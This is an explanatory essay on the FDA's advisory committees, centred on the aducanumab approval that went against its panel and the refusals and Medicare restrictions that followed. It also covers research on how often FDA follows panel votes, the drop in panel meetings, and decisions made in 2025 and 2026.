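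Aaron Kesselheim resigned on 10 June. In his letter to Janet Woodcock, the acting Commissioner, he called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He criticised the late switch to accelerated approval and the assumption that removing plaque would help patients. He also concluded that FDA could not properly use the panel's scientific advice in its decisions.

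## What did the panel's objection change after the approval?

Aducanumab failed commercially. Some hospitals declined to give it, the European regulator refused to approve it, Medicare would pay for it only in studies, and Biogen abandoned it in January 2024. Most of these decisions relied on the trial results the panel had already seen, and few of the decision-makers mentioned the panel. The panel's vote probably mattered mainly because it helped push the FDA towards accelerated approval, which Medicare later treated more strictly than ordinary approval.

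### Hospitals and the Veterans Health Administration

In July 2021, about five weeks after the approval, two large American health systems, Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai, decided not to give patients the drug. In a statement that appears in Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai say they won’t administer Aduhelm*, Cleveland Clinic attributed its decision to its own experts' review of the safety and efficacy data and didn't mention FDA's panel. Its doctors could still prescribe aducanumab, but their patients had to go elsewhere for the infusions.

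AJMC's *What We're Reading*, which summarises a New York Times report, instead links the refusals to calls for a federal investigation of FDA's decision. This explanation probably fits Mount Sinai better than Cleveland Clinic, which gave a different reason. Some Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers also refused to pay for the drug because they considered it investigational, according to Managed Healthcare Executive.

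The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US veterans, left aducanumab off its list of approved drugs in August. Reuters' *U.S. Veterans Health Administration turns down Biogen Alzheimer's drug* (2021) gives the agency's reasons as the risk of serious side effects and "the lack of evidence of a positive impact on cognition". The agency said the price of $56,000 a year was not the deciding factor, according to Citeline's *VA's Aduhelm Restrictions*.

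The scientific review behind this decision is VA Pharmacy Benefits Management Services' *Aducanumab Monograph* (2021). It doesn't mention the panel's vote, but it takes much of its trial data from the panel's joint briefing document. The VA reviewers used that data to recommend against the drug, although the briefing document favoured it.

The reviewers included a favourable post hoc analysis of patients who had joined late enough to receive every high dose. It found a benefit of 0.51 points on the CDR-SB across both trials. They also compared EMERGE with studies of existing dementia drugs. Those drugs had improved scores by about 1 to 2.5 points on a version of ADAS-Cog and 0.5 to 1 point on the MMSE, while high-dose aducanumab had improved them by 1.4 and 0.6 points. The comparison is rough because about half the trial patients were already taking other Alzheimer's drugs, so any benefit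 from aducanumab would have been additional. Even so, aducanumab did not look clearly better than much cheaper tablets that don't cause brain swelling.

The agency allowed exceptions. A specialist could prescribe aducanumab to a carefully selected patient after genetic testing and brain scans, if the hospital could monitor for swelling and bleeding.

### The European refusal

On 16 December 2021, the European Medicines Agency recommended refusing to authorise aducanumab. In its *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021), the agency gave three main reasons. Nobody had established that removing amyloid helps patients, the two main trials conflicted, and some patients had brain swelling or bleeding that doctors might not be able to manage in ordinary practice.

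The European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2022) records that Biogen asked for a re-examination but withdrew its application before the agency had finished.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) did not mention the FDA panel when explaining its refusal of aducanumab. In GeneOnline's *EMA Rejects Marketing Authorization Application of Aduhelm*, an outside academic, Robert Howard of University College London, called the refusal consistent with the panel's vote.

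### Medicare pays only for patients in studies

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, was the most important potential buyer, since most people with Alzheimer's disease are in that age group. It can normally pay only for treatments that are "reasonable and necessary". FDA applies a different test, so Medicare can decline to cover a drug that FDA has approved.

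The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) opened a national coverage review in July 2021 and published a draft decision in January 2022. Its *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo* covers the whole class of antibodies against amyloid. CMS staff examined 12 phase 3 trials of five such drugs and concluded that none had convincingly shown a meaningful benefit to patients.

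For aducanumab, the staff relied on the conflict between EMERGE and ENGAGE, the weakness of post hoc analysis, and the risk of swelling and bleeding. They also noted that no peer-reviewed journal had yet published the two trials, so they had to take the results from FDA documents and other experts' commentary.

Unlike the hospitals and the European regulator, Medicare cited the panel. Its memo inaccurately gives the vote as "10 against approval, 0 for approval, 1 abstention". The panel never voted on approval, and the eleventh member had answered "uncertain". Arad, Bhuiyan Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Medicare Coverage of Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer’s Disease*, also describe the panel as having voted against approval. FDA's careful wording of the question evidently made little difference to how others remembered the answer.

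The memo also quotes an article by panel member Caleb Alexander that calls EMERGE's benefit "very small". Both the vote and the article appear in the memo's account of the trials, but the conclusion that follows rests on the trial results and does not mention the panel again.

Medicare's final decision, issued on 7 April 2022, set coverage terms according to the type of FDA approval. If FDA had approved a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, as it had aducanumab, Medicare would pay for it only in a randomised controlled trial under FDA's rules for experimental drugs or in a trial supported by the National Institutes of Health. If approval rested on direct evidence of clinical benefit, Medicare would accept studies without random assignment. CMS's *Medicare Coverage Policy for Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid* (2022) limits both kinds of coverage to patients with mild cognitive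 impairment or mild dementia and confirmed amyloid.

Biogen said the decision "effectively denies all Medicare beneficiaries access" to aducanumab, Managed Healthcare Executive reported. This was only a slight exaggeration. Patients could still get the drug by joining a trial, but they might receive a placebo instead.

The decision also affected drugs the panel had not considered. Arad and colleagues had warned that Medicare was judging the whole class mostly on aducanumab and older antibodies, and that it had not explained what evidence would be sufficient. In late 2022, after lecanemab succeeded in phase 3, the Alzheimer's Association, supported by more than 200 researchers, asked Medicare to reconsider, but Medicare kept the rule. When lecanemab received accelerated approval in January 2023, patients outside trials had to wait another six months for coverage.

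The FDA gave lecanemab traditional approval on 6 July 2023. On the same day, according to CMS's *Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid for the Treatment of Alzheimer’s Disease (AD)*, Medicare approved a national study that doctors could join by submitting data when treatment began and every six months for up to two years.

### The end of aducanumab

Biogen earned only about $3 million from aducanumab in 2021, enough to pay for about 54 full years of treatment at the original list price. More than 54 patients must have started the drug, since nobody could have had a full year of treatment by December.

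In December 2021, Biogen halved the price to $28,200 a year and announced that it would start enrolling about 1,300 people in the confirmatory trial the following May, according to Alzforum's *European Regulators Turn Down Aduhelm; Price Drops*. Sales were therefore already very poor before Medicare published its draft decision. Medicare's review may still have contributed, because hospitals had good reason to delay buying an expensive drug that their main payer might not cover.

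Biogen announced at the end of January 2024 that it was giving up the drug and the unfinished trial meant to confirm its benefit. A later update to Chan's *Some Hospitals Refuse to Offer Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm* (2021) attributes the decision to financial concerns and reports that supplies for existing patients were due to end in November 2024.

### How much of this did the panel cause?

The European refusal is the best evidence that aducanumab would have struggled even without the panel's vote against it. European regulators reviewed the same trials, had no obligation to defer to the FDA's panel, and raised similar objections. They probably knew about the vote, but two identically designed trials with opposite results would have worried them anyway.

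Price seems to have mattered less than many people assumed. CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Tracking Sheet* states that Medicare does not consider a treatment's cost in this kind of decision. Medicare proposed its restrictions a few weeks after Biogen halved the price, and it kept them. But the original price may have influenced how closely Medicare examined the drug. Medicare had already raised its standard monthly premium for 2022 by $21.60 and attributed about half of the increase to possible spending on aducanumab.

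Aducanumab's side effects mattered mainly because its benefit was so doubtful. Lecanemab and donanemab also cause brain swelling and bleeding, and Medicare pays for both drugs when doctors submit data on their patients. If aducanumab had clearly slowed the disease, more hospitals would probably have accepted the risk and the monitoring.

The panel's most important influence may have been on which type of approval FDA granted. FDA officials said they had considered accelerated approval in response to the panel's vote. If they had granted ordinary approval, aducanumab would have qualified for the looser of the two sets of coverage terms that Medicare eventually wrote. But the vote may not have been decisive, because FDA's statisticians and internal council had also opposed ordinary approval. Medicare also wrote its rules with aducanumab in mind, so it might have set different terms if the drug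 had received ordinary approval.

The briefing document and the panel meeting also made the evidence public seven months before FDA decided, which gave outside experts time to study the trials. Alexander and two other panel members, Scott Emerson and Aaron Kesselheim, used this time to write the article that Medicare later quoted. Without a panel, FDA would still have released its reviews after the approval, as it did in June 2021, but hospitals and insurers would have had much less independent analysis to consult that summer.

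The vote and the three resignations also made FDA's decision a scandal. If calls for an investigation did influence Mount Sinai, the panel deserves part of the credit, because one of the main complaints was how FDA had treated the panel's advice. The vote may also have made it easier for Medicare to disagree with FDA. Medicare almost never restricts a drug that FDA has approved, but here it could cite the objection of FDA's own advisers.

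No one can measure these effects separately. The panel's objection probably made the refusals faster and easier to defend, but most would probably have happened without it.

### The inspector general and the 2022 law

In July 2021, Janet Woodcock, FDA's acting Commissioner, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate the approval (Advisory Board, 2021). The inspector general's office also reviewed how FDA had used accelerated approval for other drugs.

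HHS OIG published *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* in January 2025. Its investigators found problems with three of the 24 drugs they reviewed: aducanumab; eteplirsen, for a muscle-wasting disease; and Makena, for preventing premature birth. FDA approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its panels or both. For two of them, it relied on analyses that were not in the sponsor's original plan. Aducanumab and Makena have since left the market, and the confirmatory trial for eteplirsen is late.

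The investigators made two recommendations. One was that FDA make sure its files properly document meetings with sponsors. FDA agreed, and in May 2026 the inspector general closed that recommendation as implemented. The other was that FDA define when its accelerated approval council, a group of senior officials, must advise on an application. FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed it as unimplemented on the same day.

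Nobody asked FDA's internal council to assess accelerated approval for aducanumab, a gap the rejected recommendation would have addressed. A rule on when officials must consult the newer council could prevent the same omission, but it would not give outside experts a say.

Congress had created that council in December 2022, in a law that also tightened accelerated approval. FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It must set the trial's conditions by the date of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every six months, and FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs when a trial fails or a company does not pursue it properly.

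These powers could have prevented the slow start to aducanumab's confirmatory trial, which was due to begin enrolling almost a year after approval. But Congress did not change FDA's power to override a panel or require FDA to consult one before granting accelerated approval. The law gives panels a possible role only when FDA proposes to withdraw a drug. The company can then ask for a panel meeting if no panel has already advised on the issue.

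### Did the later antibodies prove the panel wrong?

In 2020, the panel judged that the evidence was too weak to show that aducanumab works. It did not make the much stronger claim that the drug doesn't work. Most of those who later refused the drug made the same distinction. Medicare offered to pay for more trials because it considered EMERGE's results "preliminary but promising".

The FDA consulted the same standing committee, with different members, about lecanemab in June 2023 and donanemab in June 2024. The table compares the main results for the three drugs, using the high dose for aducanumab.

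| Drug and phase 3 trial | Difference from placebo (CDR-SB) | Patients with brain swelling | Panel vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | −0.39 | 35% | 0 yes, 10 no, 1 uncertain |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | +0.03 | 36% | Same vote |
| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | −0.45 | 13% | 6 yes, 0 no |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | −0.70 | 24% | 11 yes, 0 no |

FDA asked the two panels slightly different questions. The lecanemab panel voted on whether Clarity AD had verified a clinical benefit. The donanemab panel voted on whether the drug was effective and, separately, on whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and both of those votes were unanimous.

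The later votes show that the committee was not opposed to anti-amyloid drugs in general. The benefit in Clarity AD was only slightly larger than in EMERGE, but lecanemab's sponsor had completed its trial as planned and had no identical trial with a negative result. Lecanemab also caused brain swelling much less often than aducanumab. The committee could therefore consistently accept lecanemab and reject aducanumab.

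The later trials make it more likely that aducanumab has some benefit. Suppose, based on those trials, that a plaque-clearing antibody most likely reduces decline by 0.4 points, give or take 0.2. EMERGE and ENGAGE together gave an estimated benefit of 0.18 points, with a standard error of 0.107. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined benefit of about 0.23 points, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.41.

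The result depends on the effect assumed at the start, and a more sceptical reader could reasonably assume a smaller one, since gantenerumab failed in two trials. On this calculation, aducanumab probably helps a little, perhaps half as much as lecanemab. Patients who could not get it may therefore have missed a small benefit, but they also avoided a roughly one-in-three chance of brain swelling.

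The panel may still have been right in 2020, because a judgement that evidence is insufficient can be correct even if the drug later turns out to work. Only a completed trial of aducanumab could have settled whether it works, and Biogen ended the one it had started.

### The Cochrane review and its critics

In April 2026, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published a much more pessimistic assessment of the whole class, based on 17 placebo-controlled trials of seven antibodies. Hoffman reports in *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review* that its researchers concluded the effect on cognition and dementia severity after 18 months was "trivial" and the effect on everyday function "small at best". Francesco Nonino, who led the review, argued that the statistically significant results of early trials were too small to matter to patients,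 according to The Pharmacist's *Cochrane review finds anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no 'clinically meaningful effect'*.

Critics objected to the pooling. *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) points out that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that failed or that companies later withdrew. If two of 17 equally weighted trials find a benefit of 0.5 points and the other 15 find none, the average benefit is 0.06 points, which is a poor guide to what the two successful drugs do. One reply in *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect, Cochrane review finds* (Clinical Services Journal) warned against "taking a sledgehammer to decades of pioneering scientific study".

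The objection is a strong argument against using the review to judge lecanemab or donanemab. It is a weaker argument against the review's broader conclusion that removing amyloid does not seem to help patients much, because drugs that removed a lot of plaque and still failed are relevant to that conclusion. But several of the older antibodies removed little or no plaque, so their failure is poor evidence about antibodies that do remove it.

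Nonino's point about small benefits does not depend on the pooling. Both Medicare and the Veterans reviewers cited a 2019 study that put a meaningful decline on the CDR-SB at about 1 point for people with mild cognitive impairment and 2 points for people with mild Alzheimer's dementia. The effects of lecanemab and donanemab are both smaller than the lower figure.

That threshold is very demanding when applied to the difference between two groups. Patients on placebo in EMERGE worsened by 1.74 points in 18 months. A drug would have had to prevent 57% of that decline to reach a 1-point difference, and even a drug that stopped the disease completely would have fallen short of a 2-point difference. The 2019 study examined noticeable changes in individual patients, not differences between group averages. A small average benefit could still be worthwhile if it kept growing with longer treatment,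 but an 18-month trial cannot show whether it would.

The Cochrane dispute is therefore mostly about whether a small benefit is worth having. In 2020 the panel was judging whether aducanumab had shown a benefit at all, and its answer doesn't depend on who is right about the newer drugs.

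## How often does FDA follow its panels, and who decides whether they meet?

FDA rarely overrides a panel as it did with aducanumab. In the main studies, it followed the majority's advice in 78% to 88% of cases. But a high agreement rate does not show that the advice changed FDA's decisions, because the agency and its panel often reach the same conclusion from the same data. FDA also decides which drugs go to a panel. It sent a much smaller share of new drugs to panels in 2021 than in 2010, and for nine months in 2025 and 2026 it held no panel meetings on individual drugs.

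### Three studies of panel votes

Audrey Zhang and colleagues at Yale and New York University studied 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which panels voted on drugs or medical devices. They reduced each meeting to a single voting question and checked whether FDA took the recommended action within a year. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that FDA went against the panel in 22% of cases. FDA was stricter than the panel in 62 of these disagreements and more lenient in 21.

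That three-to-one ratio mostly reflects how the panels voted, so it overstates how much more cautious FDA is than its advisers. MedCity News reports that FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones. These rates are close, but FDA had more opportunities to be stricter because panels voted in favour more than twice as often as against.

In a 2022 Health Affairs paper, Joseph Daval and colleagues at Harvard started from FDA's decisions instead, identifying 482 new drugs that the agency had approved between 2010 and 2021. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that panels had reviewed 114 of these drugs and voted against ten, or about one a year. In three of the ten cases, panel members had objected that a surrogate endpoint might not predict a benefit to patients. Daval's study gives no agreement rate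 because it left out the drugs that FDA refused.

The team's next study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), included those drugs. The researchers reviewed the minutes of all 409 meetings that FDA's drug panels held from 2010 to 2021. FDA followed the majority's advice after 262 of 298 usable votes, or 88%. Most of the votes were on whether to approve a new drug, and the researchers checked what had happened to those drugs at two points.

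| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approved after a yes vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| FDA did not approve after a no vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 88% |

The second column leaves out eight votes because a later panel voted on the same drug. For six of those drugs, the first panel voted no and the second voted yes. One of the six was flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women. The 2022 paper counts it among its ten approvals against a negative vote, but it is a doubtful example of an override because the most recent panel had supported it.

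### Why the figures differ

The choice of deadline explains some of the difference. An approval 14 months after a favourable vote counts as a disagreement in Zhang's study but as an agreement in Daval's, which had a longer follow-up. Of the 48 new products in Zhang's study that FDA had not approved within a year of a favourable vote, FDA later approved 29.

The deadline matters even more after a no vote. FDA had approved eight of the 66 drugs that panels voted against a year later, but 20 of the remaining 60 by November 2022. At least 12 of those approvals came more than a year after the vote, and the sponsors may have produced new evidence by then. Among the drugs that FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. FDA approved aducanumab seven months after its no vote, based on the same trials. That is very different from approving a drug two years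 after a no vote, when another trial has been completed.

The longer follow-up also makes FDA look more favourable to drugs. Genevieve Kanter, who earlier studied members' financial ties under the name Pham-Kanter, compared the 97% and 67% figures in a commentary on Daval's study. She concluded that FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs", according to Craven (2023), in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*. But the two rates were almost equal after one year. Even if FDA has no bias, agreement with yes votes tends to rise over time and agreement with no votes tends to fall, because a sponsor can apply again after a refusal, whereas FDA seldom withdraws an approval.

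Daval's one-year figure of 86% is higher than Zhang's 78%, so the deadline can't fully explain the difference. Zhang's team included votes on safety measures, such as adding a warning to a label, and FDA went against 13 of those 27 votes. Removing them would raise Zhang's agreement rate only to about 80%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the medical devices in Zhang's sample, the different years, and how each team chose one vote to represent a meeting.

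The agreement rate can also depend on how tied votes are counted. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 85% agreement within a year across 88 drug meetings, counting three tied votes as disagreements. Without the ties, the rate is 88%. An older study that Daval's team cites found 72% for new drugs between 1997 and 2006.

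### Agreement is not the same as influence

FDA would sometimes agree with its panels even if it ignored them completely. In Daval's one-year figures, panels voted for 69% of new drugs and FDA approved 63%. If the votes and decisions were unrelated, they would still match about 55% of the time (0.69 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 0.37). The actual rate is far higher, so the two are clearly connected, but perhaps only because both groups judge the same trials.

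Daval and colleagues offer three possible explanations, all consistent with the same agreement rate between FDA and its panels: panels may persuade FDA, panels may predict what FDA was going to do anyway, or FDA may organise meetings to get the advice it wants.

Suppose FDA leans one way before each of 100 meetings. If the panel votes with FDA's leaning 88 times and FDA never changes its mind, the agreement rate is 88%. Now suppose the panel votes with FDA's leaning only 60 times, but FDA changes its mind in 28 of the other 40 cases. The agreement rate is still 88%, but the panels changed 28 decisions rather than none.

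FDA's choice of which applications to send to panels also affects how often it agrees with them. It will disagree more often if it sends only the hardest applications than if it sends many easy ones, even if it takes the advice equally seriously. A falling agreement rate could therefore mean that FDA has become less willing to follow advice, or that it now consults panels only about difficult drugs.

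FDA also writes the questions and the briefing document and appoints the members. The aducanumab meeting gives good reason to doubt that these powers let FDA reliably control the panel, since the panel rejected the drug despite questions and documents that favoured it. Chaudhry's study, in which half of the voters were temporary members, gives a weaker reason. If FDA chose temporary members to support decisions it had already made, they should have agreed with it much more often than permanent members did. The majority vote among temporary members matched FDA's later action at 77 of the 88 meetings, compared with 71 for permanent members, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

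### What evidence would show influence?

To tell whether a panel's advice mattered, researchers would need to know FDA's intended decision before the panel met. They could classify the agency's briefing documents as favourable or unfavourable and look only at the meetings where the panel then voted the other way. If FDA usually followed the panel in those cases, the advice probably mattered. This would take fairly little work because the documents are public. The main weakness is that the documents mostly record reviewers' views, and the senior officials who sign decisions may already disagree with the reviewers.

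Close votes could provide a second test. A drug that wins by 7 to 6 is probably very similar to one that loses by 6 to 7, so if FDA approved narrow winners much more often than narrow losers, that would suggest the vote itself influences FDA. But FDA may reasonably treat both results as a divided panel. Zhang's team found that FDA was more likely to go against a panel when its members were split. That suggests FDA considers the size of the majority, although panels also tend to split when the evidence is unclear, which makes FDA more likely to disagree with them anyway.

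FDA could get a clearer answer by running an experiment. For applications where a panel would be useful but not essential, officials could record the decision they expected to make and then choose at random which drugs went to a panel. If officials changed their minds more often after panel meetings than without them, the meetings must have caused the difference. The experiment would take years because FDA has few suitable applications, and it would measure the effect on FDA but not on doctors and insurers.

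### Other overrides

Before aducanumab, the best-known case of FDA going against its panel was its September 2016 approval of eteplirsen, the first drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles. The panel had voted against the drug, and critics doubted the trial.

FDA approved selinexor for the blood cancer multiple myeloma in July 2019, although its panel had voted 8 to 5 to wait for phase 3 results. MedCity News reports that FDA had seen early phase 3 data that were still confidential. An agency with more information than its panel can have a good reason to disagree, but outsiders could not check that reason here. One panel member argued that FDA should have delayed its decision until the data were public.

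FDA also sometimes declines to approve drugs that its panels support. In 2018, a panel voted 12 to 8 for volanesorsen, and FDA had not approved it by November 2022. These cases usually attract less attention, perhaps because patients can't be harmed by a drug they never receive, and the people who might have benefited are hard to identify.

In Daval's 2022 paper, aducanumab was the only drug for which FDA had explained in detail why it went against a negative vote. Critics also attacked FDA more for this decision than for any other. FDA's medical review included a "response and rebuttal" section that answered the panel's objections, and the researchers recommended that section as a model.

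In 2025, FDA went against three of seven panel votes, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved Zusduri, for bladder cancer, and Blenrep, for multiple myeloma, after negative votes, and refused SI-6603, a treatment for slipped discs, after a positive one. From 2020 to 2024, by Jefferies' count, FDA went against 16% of panel votes.

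Seven votes are too few to show that FDA had changed its approach. If the true override rate were still 16%, FDA would override at least three of seven votes about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the 2025 rate runs from 10% to 82%. The bank also seems to count fewer kinds of meeting than the academic studies do. It found five meetings in 2020, while Daval's team found 18, so its percentages are not directly comparable with theirs.

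### The law on referring drugs to a panel

The 2007 law that capped conflict-of-interest waivers also gave FDA a weak duty to consult panels. Before FDA approves a drug whose active ingredient it has never approved, it must either refer the drug to a panel or summarise in its letter to the sponsor why it did not, and a sentence or two is enough. Daval's team found that FDA had given only broad reasons, and they asked it to publish criteria so that the public could check individual decisions against them.

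The duty also applies only to drugs that FDA approves, so the agency does not have to explain why it refused a drug without consulting a panel. This mattered for deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection* recounts that one FDA official had scheduled a panel meeting, but Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's biologics centre, reportedly cancelled it on his own authority. FDA refused the therapy in July 2025.

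A sponsor may well want a panel meeting when FDA does not, since the sponsor can challenge the agency's reviewers in public there. Prasad may have had a good reason to think the meeting unnecessary, but no rule required him to publish his reasoning.

### Fewer meetings

As an academic, Daval was already worried about how rarely FDA consulted panels. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a panel fell from more than half in 2010 and 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. Drug panel meetings of all kinds fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and those on approving new drugs fell from 26 to eight.

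Daval and colleagues suggest that FDA may have become more selective about convening panels, may rely more on its own reviewers, or may want to avoid the cost of meetings. The pandemic could explain part of the drop in 2020 and 2021, but FDA could hold meetings online, and the decline had begun well before the pandemic.

FDA also rarely went back to a panel that had voted no. Panels voted a second time on only eight drugs in the 12 years, so when FDA approved a rejected drug years later, outside experts had usually not reviewed the new evidence in public. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, interprets this as an attempt to avoid scrutiny and protect the agency's reputation. That is possible, but Daval's data don't show why FDA seldom reconvened panels. FDA may also have seen little point in another meeting when a new trial had a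 clear result.

### The 2025 proposal to end meetings on individual drugs

In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then director of FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending panel meetings on specific drugs. "I don't think they're needed," he told a meeting of product developers, according to BioSpace, which cited KFF Health News. He thought the reviews were redundant and created too much work for companies and FDA. He later seemed to back away from these comments, and he resigned in November during an inquiry into his personal conduct. Jefferies nevertheless described the phase-out as a decision FDA had made.

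Many meetings end with the panel and FDA in agreement, as Tidmarsh said, but FDA cannot know beforehand which ones will. Even when they agree, a public meeting lets doctors and patients examine the evidence before the decision.

In March 2026, an FDA official also complained that too many committee members do not prepare for meetings, according to Sutter (2026), in *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled*. The complaint is believable, since part-time advisers get little time to read such long documents, but sending shorter documents earlier would be a better response than holding no meetings.

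An anonymous FDA insider told BioSpace that a cancer panel in May 2025 had been in "absolute chaos", partly because a government hiring freeze had stopped FDA from adding temporary members who knew the diseases under discussion. Chaudhry found that temporary members normally make up half the voters, so such a freeze could do a lot of damage.

FDA meanwhile tried a different format, called expert panels. In the summer of 2025 it held one on antidepressants in pregnancy and another on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics called both one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the non-profit National Center for Health Research, thought that FDA "didn't want any real difference of opinion". When panelists already agree, the audience learns little and FDA gets less warning of objections that others will raise later.

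### The nine-month gap

FDA's last panel of 2025 on a drug application met in July. Its members voted 10 to 1 that the sponsors of Rexulti, an antipsychotic, had not adequately shown that it works for post-traumatic stress disorder. FDA declined to approve the drug for that use in September. No panel considered another drug application until 30 April 2026, although FDA's vaccine advisers met twice in between to choose strains for seasonal vaccines.

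Consultants interviewed for McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* suggested several causes besides Tidmarsh's proposal. FDA had lost staff and limited the role of people with industry ties, and its drug centre was on its fifth leader in 16 months. Meetings take months to plan, so frequent changes of leadership could have stopped them without anyone deciding to. The evidence doesn't show how much of the gap was deliberate.

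### What FDA did after the 2026 meetings

Since April 2026, FDA has ruled on at least three drugs that had gone to a panel. The table also includes Rexulti, the last drug before the gap.

| Drug and disease | Panel vote | FDA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rexulti, post-traumatic stress disorder | July 2025: 1 yes, 10 no | Refused, September 2025 |
| Camizestrant, breast cancer | April 2026: 3 yes, 6 no | Accelerated approval, September 2026 |
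| Deramiocel, Duchenne muscular dystrophy | July 2026: 3 yes, 9 no | Refused, November 2026 |
| RP1, melanoma | July 2026: 10 yes, 3 no | Accelerated approval, August 2026 |

A simple count gives three agreements and one override, but it conceals a lot about how FDA used the advice.

AstraZeneca's camizestrant trial tested a new way of timing breast cancer treatment. When a blood test found a mutation that makes the cancer resistant to standard hormone therapy, doctors switched patients to camizestrant before scans showed the cancer growing. The switch delayed growth, but the panel voted 6 to 3 that AstraZeneca had not shown a clinically meaningful benefit. Members repeatedly raised the lack of proof that patients lived longer, although the trial had not been designed to detect this.

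After the vote, FDA postponed its decision to review additional analyses it had requested from the company (Fierce Biotech, *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*). It granted accelerated approval on 4 September. When it announced the approval, FDA (2026) acknowledged that it was "not yet confirmed" whether switching early gives patients a meaningful benefit, and it required confirmatory studies.

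FDA therefore largely accepted the panel's judgement of the evidence but still approved camizestrant, much as it had done with aducanumab. The case for camizestrant was stronger in one respect, because a delay in cancer growth is closer to something patients would notice than a reduction in plaque is. FDA had also asked for more evidence after the vote.

FDA had already refused RP1, a modified virus for advanced melanoma, twice. Its reviewers told the panel that the main trial was "not interpretable", partly because they couldn't separate the effect of RP1 from that of the approved drug given with it. The panel met on 30 July, three days before FDA's decision was due. Don Fink, a former FDA biologist, predicted in BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust* that the agency had made up its mind and would refuse the drug a third time.

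The panel voted 10 to 3 in favour, and FDA approved RP1 a week later. BioSpace's *Third time's the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight* quotes one supporter on the panel who still called the data "messy". FDA's reviewers had publicly leaned against approval, so the decision looks like strong evidence that the panel influenced the agency. But FDA's new leaders had been reversing their predecessors' decisions on other treatments since the spring. They may already have wanted to approve RP1, in which case the vote didn't change their minds but gave them support against their own reviewers.

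**Deramiocel.** The day before the RP1 meeting, the same committee considered Capricor's therapy, which had finally reached a panel a year after FDA first refused to approve it. FDA asked the committee whether there was substantial evidence that the therapy treats cardiomyopathy, the heart disease that often kills people with Duchenne. The company's main trial measured arm function as its primary endpoint and heart function only as a secondary one.

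The panel voted 9 to 3 against. BioSpace's *FDA reviewers vote against approval of Capricor's DMD therapy* reports that one member, Cynthia Tifft, was frustrated with the question's wording and began her explanation with "Given the question that was asked". Capricor Therapeutics (2026) objected that the question covered a narrower use than it had proposed and that nobody had voted on overall benefit and risk. It described the panel's separate discussion of arm function as supportive. The company had an obvious interest in that reading, but BioSpace also found that discussion more positive.

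Capricor then sought approval for arm function instead, and FDA refused that too in November. Anyone compiling agreement rates would probably count this as FDA following its panel, even though the panel had never voted on approval for arm function.

FDA also based its refusal on what it called "serious data integrity violations" by Capricor, including breaches of blinding and changes to the statistical plan after the fact, according to *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026). Capricor says it stands behind the integrity of its data. If FDA is right, the trial's results are unreliable for both the heart and the arms, and another vote would have mattered less. But FDA and Capricor had already disputed the statistical plan in July, so FDA could have asked the panel whether the trial was reliable enough to support any use.

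Kyle Diamantas, the acting Commissioner who oversaw the July meetings, is leaving FDA. On 30 November, the health secretary announced that Sara Brenner would take over (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Under the 2007 law, she could again stop sending new drugs to panels, as long as FDA gave its reasons when it approved them.

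## Would binding panel votes give better decisions?

If panels could block approvals, FDA would probably approve fewer drugs that don't work, but patients would wait longer for some that do. Most proposals to strengthen panels don't include a veto. They might, for example, require FDA to answer a panel's objections in public, or to return to the panel when the agency changes its reason for approving a drug. These rules would delay fewer useful drugs than a veto would, and they fit more easily within the US Constitution.

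### Making FDA explain itself

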